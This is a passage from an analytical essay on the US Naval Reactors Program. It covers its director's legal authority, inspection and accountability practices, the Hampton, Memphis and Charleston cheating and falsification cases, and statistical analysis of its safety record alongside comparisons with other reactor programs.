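| John Richardson | 2012–2015 | 3 years |
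| James Caldwell | 2015–2024 | 8 to 9 years |
| William Houston | 2024–present | In office |

The six former directors who followed Rickover served an average of seven years, and four of them stayed for about eight years or more. All six were admirals, although the order allows a civilian director. Houston's term would normally run until 2032.

Richardson left after about three years to become Chief of Naval Operations. The order limits who can remove a director, but it doesn't stop a director from accepting a promotion. The Navy could in principle use promotion to get rid of a director it found difficult, though nothing suggests that it did so here. The Program benefited from having a former director who understood its work as head of the Navy, but it had to adjust to a new director five years early. Caldwell's longer term then restored some stability.

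The order also can't be the reason the Program survived before 1982. By then the Navy had moved it through five different office codes while reorganizing its shipbuilding staff, and it had belonged to three civilian agencies in turn, but it had kept its two-sided structure. Rickover's reputation, his support in Congress and the success of the ships probably protected it. The fairest test of the law is what has happened since he left. In the 1999 reorganization, for example, Congress clearly took care to keep the order in force.

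### The Navy's 2026 reorganization

In another test now under way, the Navy is moving much of the work of Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains its ships, to new offices under portfolio acquisition executives. Roughly 70% of the command's functions and staff are leaving, according to NR-HA. Naval Reactors is formally part of the command, as its Code 08.

*Navy Establishes Aviation, Mission Systems, Munitions PAEs in Acquisition Reform Push* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Navy has nine of these executives, including one for undersea systems. Each is responsible for a group of programs and the related technical, contracting and maintenance work. *Navy Establishes PAE Maritime for Shipbuilding Oversight* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the office for aircraft carriers and other surface ships started work in July. The Navy wants to deliver equipment faster by giving one person authority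 over each group.

This conflicts with how Naval Reactors works, at least on paper. A carrier's portfolio executive is supposed to control the ship's technical work, but the 1982 order puts the director in charge of "all technical aspects" of nuclear propulsion. The order has the force of law, so the Navy can't give the new executives decisions about the reactor unless Congress agrees. The Navy can still reorganize the offices around Naval Reactors, and the director may have to deal with more powerful counterparts when a reactor problem threatens to delay a ship.

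NR-HA says the effect on Naval Reactors isn't yet public. The director's direct reporting line to the Chief of Naval Operations and authority to stop a ship from sailing on schedule are the most important things to watch. A new name for the command or a new office code would matter much less, since the Program has been through many changes of both kinds.

### The case against so much authority

Rickover's behavior is the obvious argument against giving one person this much power. Beach says Rickover controlled huge sums in contracts and could use them to damage people and companies, and that many in industry feared and hated him. Executives sometimes had to be servile to keep their companies' contracts. Officers who disagreed with him too openly could lose their jobs.

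NASA's report quotes Rickover urging managers to encourage open disagreement and have people write down their arguments. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since Rickover may have welcomed technical arguments from engineers he had chosen while bullying contractors and naval officers who challenged his authority. But the written procedure alone isn't enough to judge how freely people spoke under him.

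Beach argues in Rickover's defense that the results were superb and that his faults helped to produce them. The order is a better answer, because it keeps the director's technical powers but limits the director's term. A contractor who falls out with the director can expect a new director within about eight years. Rickover's successors have also had to work with the Navy's leadership, because they lack his independent following in Congress.

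In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy censured Rickover for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, which owned Electric Boat, while he oversaw its submarine work. Rickover said the gifts had never influenced his decisions. That may be true, and he was famously hard on the company, but Beach's claim that he allowed himself no financial excess of any kind looks too generous. The director has great influence over contracts that few companies compete for, so even small gifts make it harder for others to trust the director's decisions. The order's eight-year limit doesn't address this problem, which calls for ethics rules and outside auditors.

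Concentrated authority can also shut out other designs. Once Naval Reactors has decided against a type of reactor, no other part of the Navy can build one to show the decision was wrong. The Program has used pressurized water in every new plant since *Seawolf*, and its design policy is to avoid changing what works unless the change has a clear benefit. A critic could reasonably ask whether a better design has gone unexplored for 60 years.

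The Program replies that it did explore the alternatives. NR-HA says that early studies considered three reactor types and had ruled out the gas-cooled one by the summer of 1950. The Program then built full-scale versions of the other two and ran them at sea. *Seawolf*'s steam generators leaked, and its liquid sodium coolant could react dangerously with water inside a submarine. Another advantage of ordinary water is that its radioactivity fades quickly, so crews can enter the reactor compartment for repairs within minutes of shutting down.

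This is a strong case for the choice the Program made in the 1950s, but weaker evidence that the choice is still right, because nobody has built a recent rival for comparison. Concentrated authority hasn't always made the Program cautious. In its early years it backed zirconium, a metal then rare and expensive, as a covering for reactor fuel, and developed ways to make it in quantity. Civilian reactors around the world later used it too.

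The most serious objection is that Naval Reactors regulates what it builds. The order makes the same director responsible for designing the reactors, keeping them available to the fleet, and setting and enforcing the safety rules. For a civilian power plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces the rules and a separate company runs the reactor. Most of Naval Reactors' technical requirements are also secret, so outside engineers can't easily check them.

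Naval Reactors replies that responsibility should stay with the people who do the work. A Knolls manager told NASA that outside reviews don't reduce the duty of those in charge to keep a reactor safe. Outsiders do review some of the program's work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee on reactor safety review each new type of naval plant, and environmental regulators oversee whatever the law hasn't assigned to Naval Reactors. In the early 1990s Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, spent 14 months examining the laboratories and training reactors, with full access to staff and records, and found no significant deficiencies.

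The audit is good evidence because the General Accounting Office had no stake in the Program's success. But it was a single review, done more than 30 years ago, and it covered sites ashore. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews each new design, but new designs can be decades apart, and NASA doesn't say whether the Commission can reject a design or only comment on it. So for most of a reactor's life, the people checking it work for the same director as the people who designed it, and the public depends on that director to act on what the checkers find.

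## Holding individuals to account and detecting decline

The people who check the Program's reactors need honest records and reports from the people who run them. To get these, Rickover made a named person answer for every piece of work. The Program still quotes him in its official overview as saying that responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single individual". In his view, you can share or delegate it and still have all of it, and you have it even if you don't realize you do. If nobody can point to the person responsible after something goes wrong, he said, then nobody was ever really responsible.

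Suppose a submarine's captain tells the chief engineer to have the reactor's water tested. The engineer gives the job to a chief petty officer, who gives it to a technician, and the technician skips a test. In many organizations the first three could say they had passed the job on. Under Rickover's rule all four are fully responsible, so the first three each have a strong reason to check the person below them. But they also have a reason to hope that nobody finds out, because the technician's failure is theirs too.

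### From the logbook to the director

Operators on watch write down readings such as temperatures and pressures at set times and sign for them. A supervisor then reviews and signs the log. If a pump fails later, engineers can look up how it was running and who was watching it. A technician can also sign for an invented reading, so a signature doesn't prove that the reading was taken.

Captains also write to the director, and headquarters tells them to report anything odd rather than assume headquarters already knows. Headquarters usually hears the same news from others too, which Naval Reactors' managers have compared to a race to report it first.

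After an incident, the people involved hold a critique, a meeting that leads to a written account of what happened and why. It works roughly like this:

1. They put all the facts on the table, including what each person saw and did.
2. They look for the root cause.
3. They write a list of corrective actions.
4. Other engineers challenge the list, then check that the work gets done.

People who have settled on a cause tend to look for facts that fit it, so it makes sense to establish the facts first.

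The director also gets involved when a headquarters representative orders a training reactor to shut down. The site has to explain the problem and the solution to the director, who must agree before the reactor can restart. Naval Reactors' managers said in 2003 that representatives rarely had to stop any work, because the sites usually stopped it first.

### Why small deviations count

Most of what crews report is far too minor to cause an accident. One missed water test almost certainly does no harm. But impurities in the water can slowly damage the metal, and crews detect them by testing regularly. Naval Reactors says it tries to prevent big problems by working on small ones.

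Small deviations are also worth tracking because serious accidents are too rare to show whether safety is getting worse. Suppose a fleet of 97 reactors has one serious accident every 1,000 reactor-years, or about one every ten years. If the risk doubled, the fleet could easily go another decade before anyone was sure. But if each reactor has ten small deviations a year, the fleet has 970. Chance would typically move that total by about 30, so a rise to 1,160 would be a clear warning.

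This only works if people keep reporting. If a captain shouts at people who admit mistakes, there will probably be fewer reports, and the ship will look safer on paper.

### The yearly reactor examination

About once a year, inspectors from a Nuclear Propulsion Examining Board come aboard each nuclear ship for an Operational Reactor Safeguards Examination (ORSE). The senior inspector has commanded a ship, and the other three are usually former chief engineers. The boards work for the Navy's fleet commanders, so the inspectors don't answer to the captain they are examining.

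They test the crew in several ways:

- They read the logs and the maintenance, chemistry and training records to see whether the crew did the required work.
- They stage casualties, such as a leak or a loss of electrical power, and watch how the crew responds.
- They give written tests and interview operators about how the plant works.

The board then grades the ship on a scale from excellent to unsatisfactory. A crew that fails has to retrain and pass another examination, and the Navy can keep the ship from operating its reactor normally until then. The captain or the chief engineer can also lose their job over a failure.

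The drills are the hardest part to fake, because the inspectors can see whether the crew controls the plant, while records are much easier to falsify. If a crew has falsified 30 of a year's 365 daily water tests and an inspector checks 20 days at random, the chance of picking at least one false entry is about 83%. But a false entry looks much like a true one, and if the inspector recognizes only one in five, the chance of catching the crew falls to about 28%.

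Headquarters separately audits shipyards and laboratories, and it sends the engineers responsible for the technical requirements instead of professional auditors. Before they arrive, the site has to assess itself and hand over the results. These engineers then judge whether the self-assessment was honest and thorough, and any problem it missed counts as a further finding. This gives managers a good reason to admit a weakness, because hiding it would create a second problem for them.

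### *Hampton*: invented water tests

In 2007, near the end of the attack submarine *Hampton*'s seven-month Pacific deployment, its squadron, the command directly above it, carried out a routine check. A chief petty officer on the squadron's staff noticed irregularities in the records, according to remarks by Vice Admiral John Donnelly in the submariners' blog post *USS Hampton* (2007). The crew had skipped required tests of the reactor's water and filled in the logs as if they had done them. HeraldNet's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks* reported that the Navy punished six people at first and said there had never been any danger.

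The Navy then relieved the captain, Commander Michael Portland. According to Fox News' *U.S. Navy fires sub commander over nuke safety issue*, a spokeswoman explained that his oversight of the crew hadn't found the problem. The Navy applied Rickover's rule strictly, since Portland lost his command for something he had failed to notice.

At that point the Navy thought the crew had missed daily checks for about a month. Its full report, released in March 2008, traced false weekly tests back to November 2006, according to Fox News' *11 aboard Navy sub disciplined for fraud cheating*. The falsification had therefore gone on for most of a year before the squadron caught it. Inspectors found no damage to the reactor core.

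The investigation also uncovered cheating on examinations. An officer said he and others had falsified scores or received answers in advance. The Navy disciplined four officers and seven enlisted sailors, and dismissed the chief engineer as well as the captain. The blog post *USS Hampton Investigation Report Released* (2008) quotes Rear Admiral Joe Walsh, the commander of the Pacific submarine force, as saying that Portland had set standards his crew couldn't meet, berated people in public and was "intolerant of failure". Walsh thought these faults had directly contributed to the cheating.

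According to the same post, the investigator accused one person, apparently the chief engineer, of deliberately appearing not to know about the violations so that he could deny responsibility. Rickover's rule that not knowing is no excuse is supposed to make this useless, but it only works if someone else eventually finds out.

Donnelly said the crew had been "pushing the easy button" to avoid long hours and hard work. The submariner who posted his remarks wanted the Navy to ask why a whole division would do that. He suggested finding out whether the tests could take less time or be done less often, but doubted that Naval Reactors would admit its method could be better. Anonymous readers disagreed about the cause. Some blamed a captain who led by fear, and others said the schools were passing weak students to fill vacancies. One replied that older sailors had been complaining about the quality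 of new ones for at least 20 years. We can't check these comments, but they show how hard it is to tell a real decline in standards from nostalgia.

### *Memphis*: answers by email

In September 2010 Admiral Kirkland Donald, then the program's director, emailed the head of the Navy about a new book in which Christopher Brownfield, a former submarine officer, described cheating on the submarine *Hartford*. Donald said there had been several notable cases among nuclear operators and that he couldn't claim to have solved the problem. Two months later the Navy discovered a cheating ring on the attack submarine *Memphis*.

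Sailors on the submarine *Memphis* received answers by email before qualification exams, took tests with nobody watching, and openly asked officers for answer keys. The submarine lost about 10% of its crew to disciplinary measures, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'*. That would be 13 people in a crew of 130. The article doesn't say how long the cheating had gone on or how the Navy discovered it.

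In Fox News' *AP enterprise exam cheating scandal hits Navy sub*, former officers said that answer keys and hints were not uncommon on other submarines, though the Navy called the cheating a rare lapse. They thought that the sailors could handle the reactors, but that commanders competing to look proficient had made the tests too hard and too remote from the work.

A member of the *Memphis* crew complained that his punishment was unfair because so many others had got away with cheating. He compared it to losing your license for life for driving 60 in a 55 zone. The inspector general of the Atlantic submarine force investigated, and the force's commander recommended closing the case because the claims were unsubstantiated. Brownfield said investigators had never contacted him.

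The sailor had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and so did Brownfield, who had a book to sell. But the submarine force was investigating itself, so it had a reason to find nothing. Brownfield also pointed out that an investigation might miss cheating because much of it took the form of hints, and the people who gave or received them might not have thought of it as cheating.

### Charleston: the Pencil Files

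The largest case involved instructors who trained new operators. On 2 February 2014, a chief electronics technician at Charleston told his superiors that experienced instructors on one of the site's two moored training ships were cheating on a written test to qualify as engineering watch supervisors. Investigators found that somebody had taken the tests and answers from a Navy computer, and that instructors had been sharing them since at least 2007. *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that the file probably disappeared between 2004 and 2006.

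The cheats called their collection the Pencil Files, and it held all 600 answers to the five versions of the test. They passed it around by personal email, on disks and on thumb drives. A "Pencil Number" indicated which version each sailor should expect. The version was easy to predict because the site used the five in a regular order. Burns (2014) explains in *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* that the site had also barely changed the questions since 2004, although Navy rules required frequent changes.

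| What happened to the 78 enlisted sailors | Number |
|---|---|
| Removed from the Program and discharged from the Navy | 34 |
| Punishment suspended because they were only slightly involved | 2 |
| Under criminal investigation as suspected ringleaders in August 2014 | 10 |
| Cleared by the director | 32 |

Excluding the 32 he cleared, the case involved 46 people at a site with about 300 instructors. Military Times' *Navy probing alleged cheating on nuke reactor work* (2014) had earlier put that number at about 150. The 46 were a large share of the staff by either count, though some of them may have already left Charleston.

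Admiral John Richardson, then the director, met each of the accused. They commonly said they had seen little risk of getting caught and were under a lot of pressure at work. He promised to reduce the pressure and strengthen ethics training, and the site tightened its control over the exams. Investigators held more than 950 interviews with over 800 people and concluded that the cheating hadn't spread beyond one unit. These interviews are the best evidence that the cheating was isolated, although they rely partly on people being honest about themselves and their friends.

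Senior people were punished less severely than on *Hampton*. Richardson gave one officer a verbal warning for poor oversight of the exams, and the investigators decided that commanders were not directly at fault. A Program spokesman said the executive officer responsible for the tests had held the post for only a small part of the time. That seems fair to him, but it exposes a weakness in Rickover's rule. The Navy changes its officers every few years, so a problem that lasts seven years can continue past the term of everyone who should have found it.

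### What the inspections caught

An inspection exposed the false water tests on *Hampton*, though only after most of a year. The exam cheating there came out later, when investigators were already questioning the crew. At Charleston, a colleague's tip exposed the cheating after any inspections of the site had missed it for seven years. The exam results would have looked good to an inspector.

This suggests that inspections are better at catching false data about equipment than false data about people. A chemist knows roughly how reactor water readings should vary from day to day, so invented numbers can look wrong. But an instructor's high test score is unlikely to raise suspicion, because it is the result an inspector hopes to see.

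### How an exam stops measuring knowledge

Brownfield's story shows how an honest officer can come under pressure to cheat. USNI Blog's *The Culture Problem Surfaces From the Deep* (2010) reprints his account of studying more than 70 hours a week aboard *Hartford* and still failing his qualification exam. Before the second attempt, he received a "study guide" that turned out to be the answer key. He gave it back and failed again, and the chief engineer began documenting his failures to fire him. A fellow officer then told him none of the others had passed honestly. He finally passed on his fifth attempt, and he says senior crew members had falsified his scores to keep headquarters from noticing.

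This is one man's account, and the blogger who reprinted it thought his views on naval strategy were foolish. But the blogger wanted the Navy to take the cheating allegations seriously, and investigators in the *Hampton* case had heard similar claims two years earlier.

The problem can also get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose 100 people take an exam and 80 know enough to pass. Ten of the others get the answers beforehand, so 90 pass. The commander sees a good result and makes the next exam harder, so that only 60 can pass honestly. This time 30 of the other 40 cheat, and 90 pass again. The pass rate hasn't changed, but the share of passes due to cheating has risen from one in nine to one in three.

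Overwork adds to the pressure to cheat, because someone who has just finished a long watch has little time to study. Sharing answers also feels less wrong when people believe the test has little to do with the job. A short-handed crew has the same reason to ignore cheating as it has to qualify newcomers leniently.

Changing the questions takes little effort and would have made the Pencil Files useless. Examiners could also follow up a sample of written tests with oral questions and investigate anyone whose two results differ widely. Neither step would lighten the workload, so people might falsify something else instead. The Charleston investigators similarly recommended reducing the motive to cheat as well as protecting the exams.

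### Does blame make people honest?

Someone who has made a mistake can admit it or hide it. Hiding it pays if

chance of getting caught × penalty for hiding it < cost of admitting it.

Suppose a sailor who is caught hiding a missed test loses their career, a loss of 100 points, while one who admits it faces extra training and embarrassment, a loss of 5 points. A sailor who cares only about the points will hide the mistake if the chance of getting caught is below 5%. If the captain humiliates people who admit mistakes, the loss from admitting one might rise to 20 points, and the sailor will then hide it at any chance below 20%. To bring that threshold back to 5%, the Navy would have to make the penalty for hiding mistakes four times as severe, but no career penalty is harsher than ending the career. It would do better to catch more people or make admitting mistakes less painful.

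Admitting a missed test also gets harder over time. A technician who missed one this morning has only a mistake to admit, but once he invents a reading, he and anyone who helped him have to admit to fraud. The threat of dismissal then gives them all a reason to stay quiet.

Fear of the consequences kept some people at Charleston quiet about cheating and led one man to report it. Investigators established that 32 people on the training ship had known about the cheating, and seven of them said they had kept quiet because they feared repercussions. The man who finally reported it had hesitated because he thought so many others were involved. Then he read about a cheating scandal at an Air Force missile base and became more worried about getting caught than about going against his colleagues. The Navy's penalties hadn't changed, but he now thought the cheating was more likely to be discovered.

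Research outside the Navy gives some support to the worry about blame. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, compared hospital nursing teams and found that the better-led teams recorded more medication errors. The most likely explanation was that their nurses felt safer reporting them. American aviation rules reflect a similar idea. Pilots can report their own violations to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator will usually waive the penalty if they do so within ten days. Deliberate violations and crimes don't qualify.

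The Program tells its critics that it also separates honest mistakes from dishonesty, and its handling of cheating fits this claim. Richardson said anyone caught cheating would usually have to leave the Program, and generally the Navy too, but he cleared 32 of the accused at Charleston and gave two others another chance. Walsh also blamed *Hampton*'s captain for being intolerant of failure, so at least one senior admiral saw harsh treatment of mistakes as a cause of dishonesty.

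This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't protect every honest officer. An officer who repeatedly fails to qualify has to leave the Program for good, even if he never cheats. One who expects to fail may therefore see that he could lose his career either way, and that cheating at least gives him a chance of keeping it. Captains face a similar risk, because the Navy can remove them for something they didn't notice. A captain who discovers an old problem aboard has to trust that the Navy will give him credit for reporting it.

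Many naval officers don't seem to have that trust. USNI News' *Lawmakers Survey* (2021) describes a survey in which sailors complained of a "zero defect" mentality that punishes single mistakes and makes people avoid risks. Some also thought that after the collisions involving the destroyers *McCain* and *Fitzgerald*, the Navy had based its discipline on public outcry instead of the causes. The survey covered the wider Navy, and neither destroyer has a reactor, so we can't assume that nuclear crews feel the same way, but their officers depend on the same Navy for promotion.

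Comparing the number of problems crews report themselves with the number inspectors find would provide better evidence. If strict accountability makes people honest, crews should report most of their own problems, and inspectors should rarely find one that the crew knew about but hadn't reported. The Program could readily make this comparison, since it already checks whether shipyards' self-assessments are honest. Publishing the totals each year, without naming ships, would let outsiders judge too.

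## Judging how well it worked and why it lasted

Naval Reactors doesn't publish how many problems its inspectors find, so outsiders have to judge the Program mainly by accidents and radiation doses. The usual summary is that the Program has had no reactor accidents in more than 7,600 reactor-years. *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, in The Canadian Record, gives a newer count of 7,700 reactor-years from 273 reactors.

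### The published record

The Program's 2026 reports make a narrower claim about accidents. Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*, write that no radiation incident in the Program's history has met the Department of Energy's test for appointing an accident investigation board. The test is a dose of 10 rem or more to one person from a source outside the body. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and federal rules allow a nuclear worker 5 rem a year. The claim rules out an accident that badly irradiated someone, but not one that damaged a reactor core while everyone stayed behind the shielding.

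The doses are very low. The people the Program monitored in 2025 received a total of 340 rem, about 2% of the 1966 peak, although the Navy now has 17% more nuclear ships and about three times as many in overhaul. Shipyard workers averaged 0.009 rem and fleet personnel 0.006. The Program adopted the 5-rem limit in 1967, 27 years before it became the general federal limit, and nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979.

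The program also releases very little radioactivity into harbors. In their environmental report, Mueller and colleagues put the total long-lived gamma radioactivity released at less than 0.002 curie in every year since 1971. That is less than the natural radioactivity in the harbor water that one submarine displaces.

Ordinary workplace injuries are rarer in the Program than in US industry in general. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) gives a rate of 0.73 injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full-time for a year, compared with 2.6 for US industry. The comparison makes the Program look slightly safer than it is, because its rate covers laboratories and training sites but not the shipyards, where people do much of the heavy work.

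### Who has checked it

Several outside bodies have looked at parts of this record and broadly agreed with it. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, examined radiation control at the Portsmouth shipyard and judged unreported accidents or undocumented exposures extremely unlikely. After a 14-month audit, the General Accounting Office concluded in a 1991 report that the laboratories measured and reported doses accurately, and that doses were lower than at commercial plants and other Energy Department sites.

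The Environmental Protection Agency's harbor surveys matched the Navy's results, but the latest ones date from 2005. Some states still take samples. Washington State does so jointly with the Puget Sound shipyard, so its check is less independent than the federal surveys were.

The White House budget office, which was grading federal programs on their management and results, also gave the Program its top rating in a 2005 review. *Detailed Information on the National Nuclear Security Administration* gives Naval Reactors 100% on three sections and 92% on the fourth. The Program lost points only for not fully demonstrating yearly gains in efficiency.

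This endorsement is weaker than it looks, because Naval Reactors' own staff evidently wrote at least part of the assessment. Several answers refer to Naval Reactors as "we". The answer on whether independent evaluations took place regularly relied mostly on audits by Naval Reactors itself and on audits its two laboratories did of each other. The Energy Department's inspector general had audited the Program's year-end accounts twice since 1996 and found no weakness, but those audits are evidence only about its bookkeeping.

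One measure in the review was the percentage of operations with no adverse effect on health or the environment. The target and the result were both 100% every year from 2003 to 2007, and a measure that never changes can't give early warning of decline.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's defense nuclear sites, would be the obvious body to do a deeper check, but its founding law excludes facilities and activities covered by the 1982 executive order on naval propulsion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new designs, but its reviews are classified.

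Congress's auditors, since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recently returned to the Program's sites to review cleanup costs. GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026) found that a partnership with the Energy Department's cleanup office was on track to save billions of dollars. The Program had estimated its total liability at four sites at $6.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026). Evidently, the Program still faces a large cleanup bill on land despite its low releases into harbors.

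### What outsiders still can't verify

Nobody outside the Program can tell from the published figures how often a reactor has come close to an accident. Even the Program's own incident counts don't reveal a trend because, as Mueller and colleagues explain in the radiation report, the Program has repeatedly widened its definition of an incident to include smaller mistakes. This is a sensible way to keep people alert, but it means that 50 incidents in one decade could be better or worse than 20 in another. The Program could solve this by also counting one category whose definition never changes.

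The laboratories and training sites report that workplace near misses have declined for nearly 20 years. This probably reflects safer work, but the numbers would also fall if staff became less likely to report near misses.

The Program's table of radiation injury claims shows another weakness of self-reporting. In 2020 the Program discovered that the table was missing 73 claims from veterans, 43 of them successful, because the Department of Veterans Affairs had supplied incomplete data. The Program corrected the table, but in 2023 it began leaving out all new veterans' claims, saying that the department was making awards without scientific justification.

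Veterans filed 1,640 claims in 2025 alone, and the department granted 128. The Program's table omits these figures and shows 73 awards for its whole history.

The Program may well be right about the science. In 89% of the 2025 cases, the lifetime dose was below 1 rem, and claims had risen sharply after a 2022 law expanded help for veterans exposed to toxic substances. The Program discloses the figures in a footnote, but a regulator with no stake in the outcome would have kept them in the table and explained its doubts beside them.

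In 2008 the Navy disclosed that the attack submarine *Houston* had been leaking slightly radioactive water for about two years because the crew and inspectors had missed a fault in the plant. The amount was far too small to hurt anyone, so the leak did not affect the program's health record.

### What zero accidents can prove

Suppose the claim of no reactor accidents is true, and count as an accident anything that seriously damages a core. The record then puts a limit on how dangerous the reactors can be. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is

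chance of no accident = e^(−rate × reactor-years).

The chance of seeing no accidents falls to 5% when the accident rate multiplied by the number of reactor-years is about 3. So 7,600 reactor-years without an accident give a 95% upper limit of 3 ÷ 7,600, or about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years. At that limit, 97 running reactors would have about one accident every 26 years.

| True accident rate | Accidents expected in 7,600 reactor-years | Chance of having none | Average gap between accidents with 97 reactors |
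|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 reactor-years | 7.6 | 0.05% | 10 years |
| 1 per 2,500 | 3.0 | 5% | 26 years |
| 1 per 5,000 | 1.5 | 22% | 52 years |
| 1 per 10,000 | 0.8 | 47% | 103 years |

The Navy's record almost certainly rules out an accident rate as high as one per 1,000 reactor-years, but it is too short to distinguish a good program from a superb one. American power companies have run civilian reactors for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and had one major meltdown, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At that rate, the Navy would have had about a one-in-five chance of a perfect record. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below one per 10,000 reactor-years, the Program would need about 230 more years without an accident.

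Even these limits depend on treating all reactor-years alike. A plant from 1960 and one from 2020 have different designs, and a reactor that spends much of the year in port faces fewer demands than one on patrol. The past 20 years account for only about 2,000 reactor-years, which on their own are consistent with a rate as high as one per 650 reactor-years.

Judging by these figures, reactor safety probably did not decline much after Rickover left in 1982. The fleet has run about 100 reactors or more ever since, accumulating over 4,000 reactor-years without him, and doses have stayed low. If the Program's standards had depended on his methods, as Beach feared, safety should have worsened. The cheating cases do show, however, that some standards slipped.

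### *Thresher* and *Scorpion*

The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines. *Thresher* sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep-dive trial off New England, with 129 people aboard. *Scorpion* sank near the Azores on 22 May 1968, with 99 aboard.

The Navy's court of inquiry thought *Thresher* was probably lost through a chain of failures:

1. A pipe joint gave way in the engine room and seawater sprayed in.
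2. The water damaged electrical equipment, and the reactor shut itself down.
3. Without the reactor, the submarine didn't have enough power to drive itself to the surface.
4. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably formed in the air lines and blocked them.

The shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's brazed pipe joints with ultrasound before the trial, and about 14% fell below the standard. It didn't test most of the others. Rickover told Congress that the way the Navy designed, built and inspected its submarines was to blame, rather than a single joint.

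By the court's account, the reactor's protective shutdown worked as designed, but it cut power when the crew most needed it. The Program later changed its procedures so that crews could restore propulsion more quickly. Some analysts of the underwater sound recordings think an electrical failure stopped the reactor before any flooding, which would give the propulsion plant a larger role in the disaster. The phrase "no reactor accident" can therefore be accurate while omitting a reactor shutdown that contributed to 129 deaths.

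Investigators never established why *Scorpion* sank. Their theories include a torpedo accident and an explosion in the ship's battery.

Neither reactor appears to have leaked fuel. Mueller and colleagues report that researchers returned to both wrecks several times, most recently in 1998, and found no sign of radioactivity from the fuel in water, sediment or marine life. The sediment did contain a little cobalt-60 from the cooling systems, at less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity. The wrecks lie more than 8,000 feet down, so this is a severe test of the fuel, but it is much weaker evidence of how the plants performed before the submarines sank.

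After the loss of *Thresher*, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program that certifies the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and let it surface after flooding. For each critical part, the shipyard must have documents proving that the material, workmanship and tests met the standard. If a document is missing, the shipyard must treat the part as defective, even if it looks perfect. Inspectors then audit the shipyard and the submarine.

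From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost only *Scorpion*, which hadn't received its full SUBSAFE certification. Better submarines and a smaller fleet presumably explain some of the improvement. Still, SUBSAFE covers the hull and the seawater systems, which Naval Reactors doesn't control, so it is the best evidence that strict technical certification can work in the Navy without a leader like Rickover.

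### Three organizations that turned out differently

The US Army ran its own reactor program from 1954, and on paper it resembled Rickover's. It worked jointly with the Atomic Energy Commission and gave operators about a year of training on a working reactor at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. It built eight small plants, mainly to supply remote bases with heat and electricity.

On 3 January 1961, three military operators were reassembling the control rod drives of one of them, the SL-1 reactor in Idaho. One of the men lifted the central rod about 20 inches, though the job needed only about four, and nobody knows why. The reactor's power surged within milliseconds, and the explosion killed all three men.

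The design made this possible, because withdrawing one rod was enough to start the reactor. Student engineers at the Program's Bettis school have to prove that their designs will stay shut down with one rod stuck out. The Army's crews had also recorded rods sticking dozens of times before the accident, and the plant had kept running. Naval Reactors tries to act on small deviations of this kind.

The Army's program continued for another 15 years after the accident. It ended because the Army could run its bases more cheaply on diesel, and no commander needed a reactor badly enough to defend the budget. The last plant, on a barge in the Panama Canal Zone, shut down in 1976.

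The Soviet navy's nuclear program, by contrast, outlived the Soviet Union but had repeated reactor accidents. The navy needed nuclear submarines to compete with the Americans, and built about 250 of them, most with two reactors. In 1961 a coolant leak on the submarine *K-19* forced sailors to improvise a cooling system inside the reactor compartment, because the designers hadn't provided a working backup. Eight of the sailors died of radiation within weeks. Nine men died after a reactor accident on *K-27* in 1968, and an explosion during a refueling near Vladivostok killed ten in 1985.

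A refueling accident in 1965 brings the Soviet total to at least four. If the Soviet fleet ran for around 6,000 reactor-years, a rough figure, it had about one accident every 1,500 reactor-years. At that rate, the US Navy would have had less than a 1% chance of running for 7,600 reactor-years without one. The difference between the two fleets is therefore very unlikely to be luck, provided the American record is accurate. But the comparison can't show what caused the difference, because the Soviets built faster, used different designs and trained their crews differently.

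The third case comes from the US Navy's own surface fleet. In 2003 it replaced the months-long classroom course for new officers with computer discs, which they were supposed to study aboard ship between other duties. This saved money. The Navy brought back a shorter classroom course about nine years later, but by 2017 many officers who had trained from the discs were running departments.

That summer the destroyers *Fitzgerald* and *John S. McCain* collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. Investigators blamed poor seamanship, fatigue and weak training, among other causes. Congress's auditors had found that 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired. The training cut doesn't fully explain the collisions, because overwork and long deployments also contributed. But commanders kept sending ships to sea after the crews' qualifications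 ran out, and nobody with separate technical authority stopped them.

Nuclear submarines have also had navigation accidents. *San Francisco*, now one of the moored training ships in Charleston, struck an undersea mountain in 2005, and one sailor died. *Connecticut* struck another in 2021. The officers aboard had passed the director's interview and the same schools as everyone else in the submarine force, and the reactors came through both accidents safely. Naval Reactors supervises how these officers run a reactor but not how they navigate. High standards in one job seem to carry over to another only if someone enforces them there too.

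### Can an organization be too reliable for its technology?

Researchers have argued for four decades about whether an organization can run dangerous, complicated technology for long without a disaster. The optimists study "high-reliability organizations," which have far fewer serious accidents than expected given their complexity.

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts helped start this research with *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), a study of flight operations on aircraft carriers. They wanted to know how young crews with constant turnover could launch and land jets safely on a crowded deck. They concluded that sailors train continuously, watch each other's work and have overlapping duties, so one person can catch another's mistake. Rank governs routine matters, but when operations speed up, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem.

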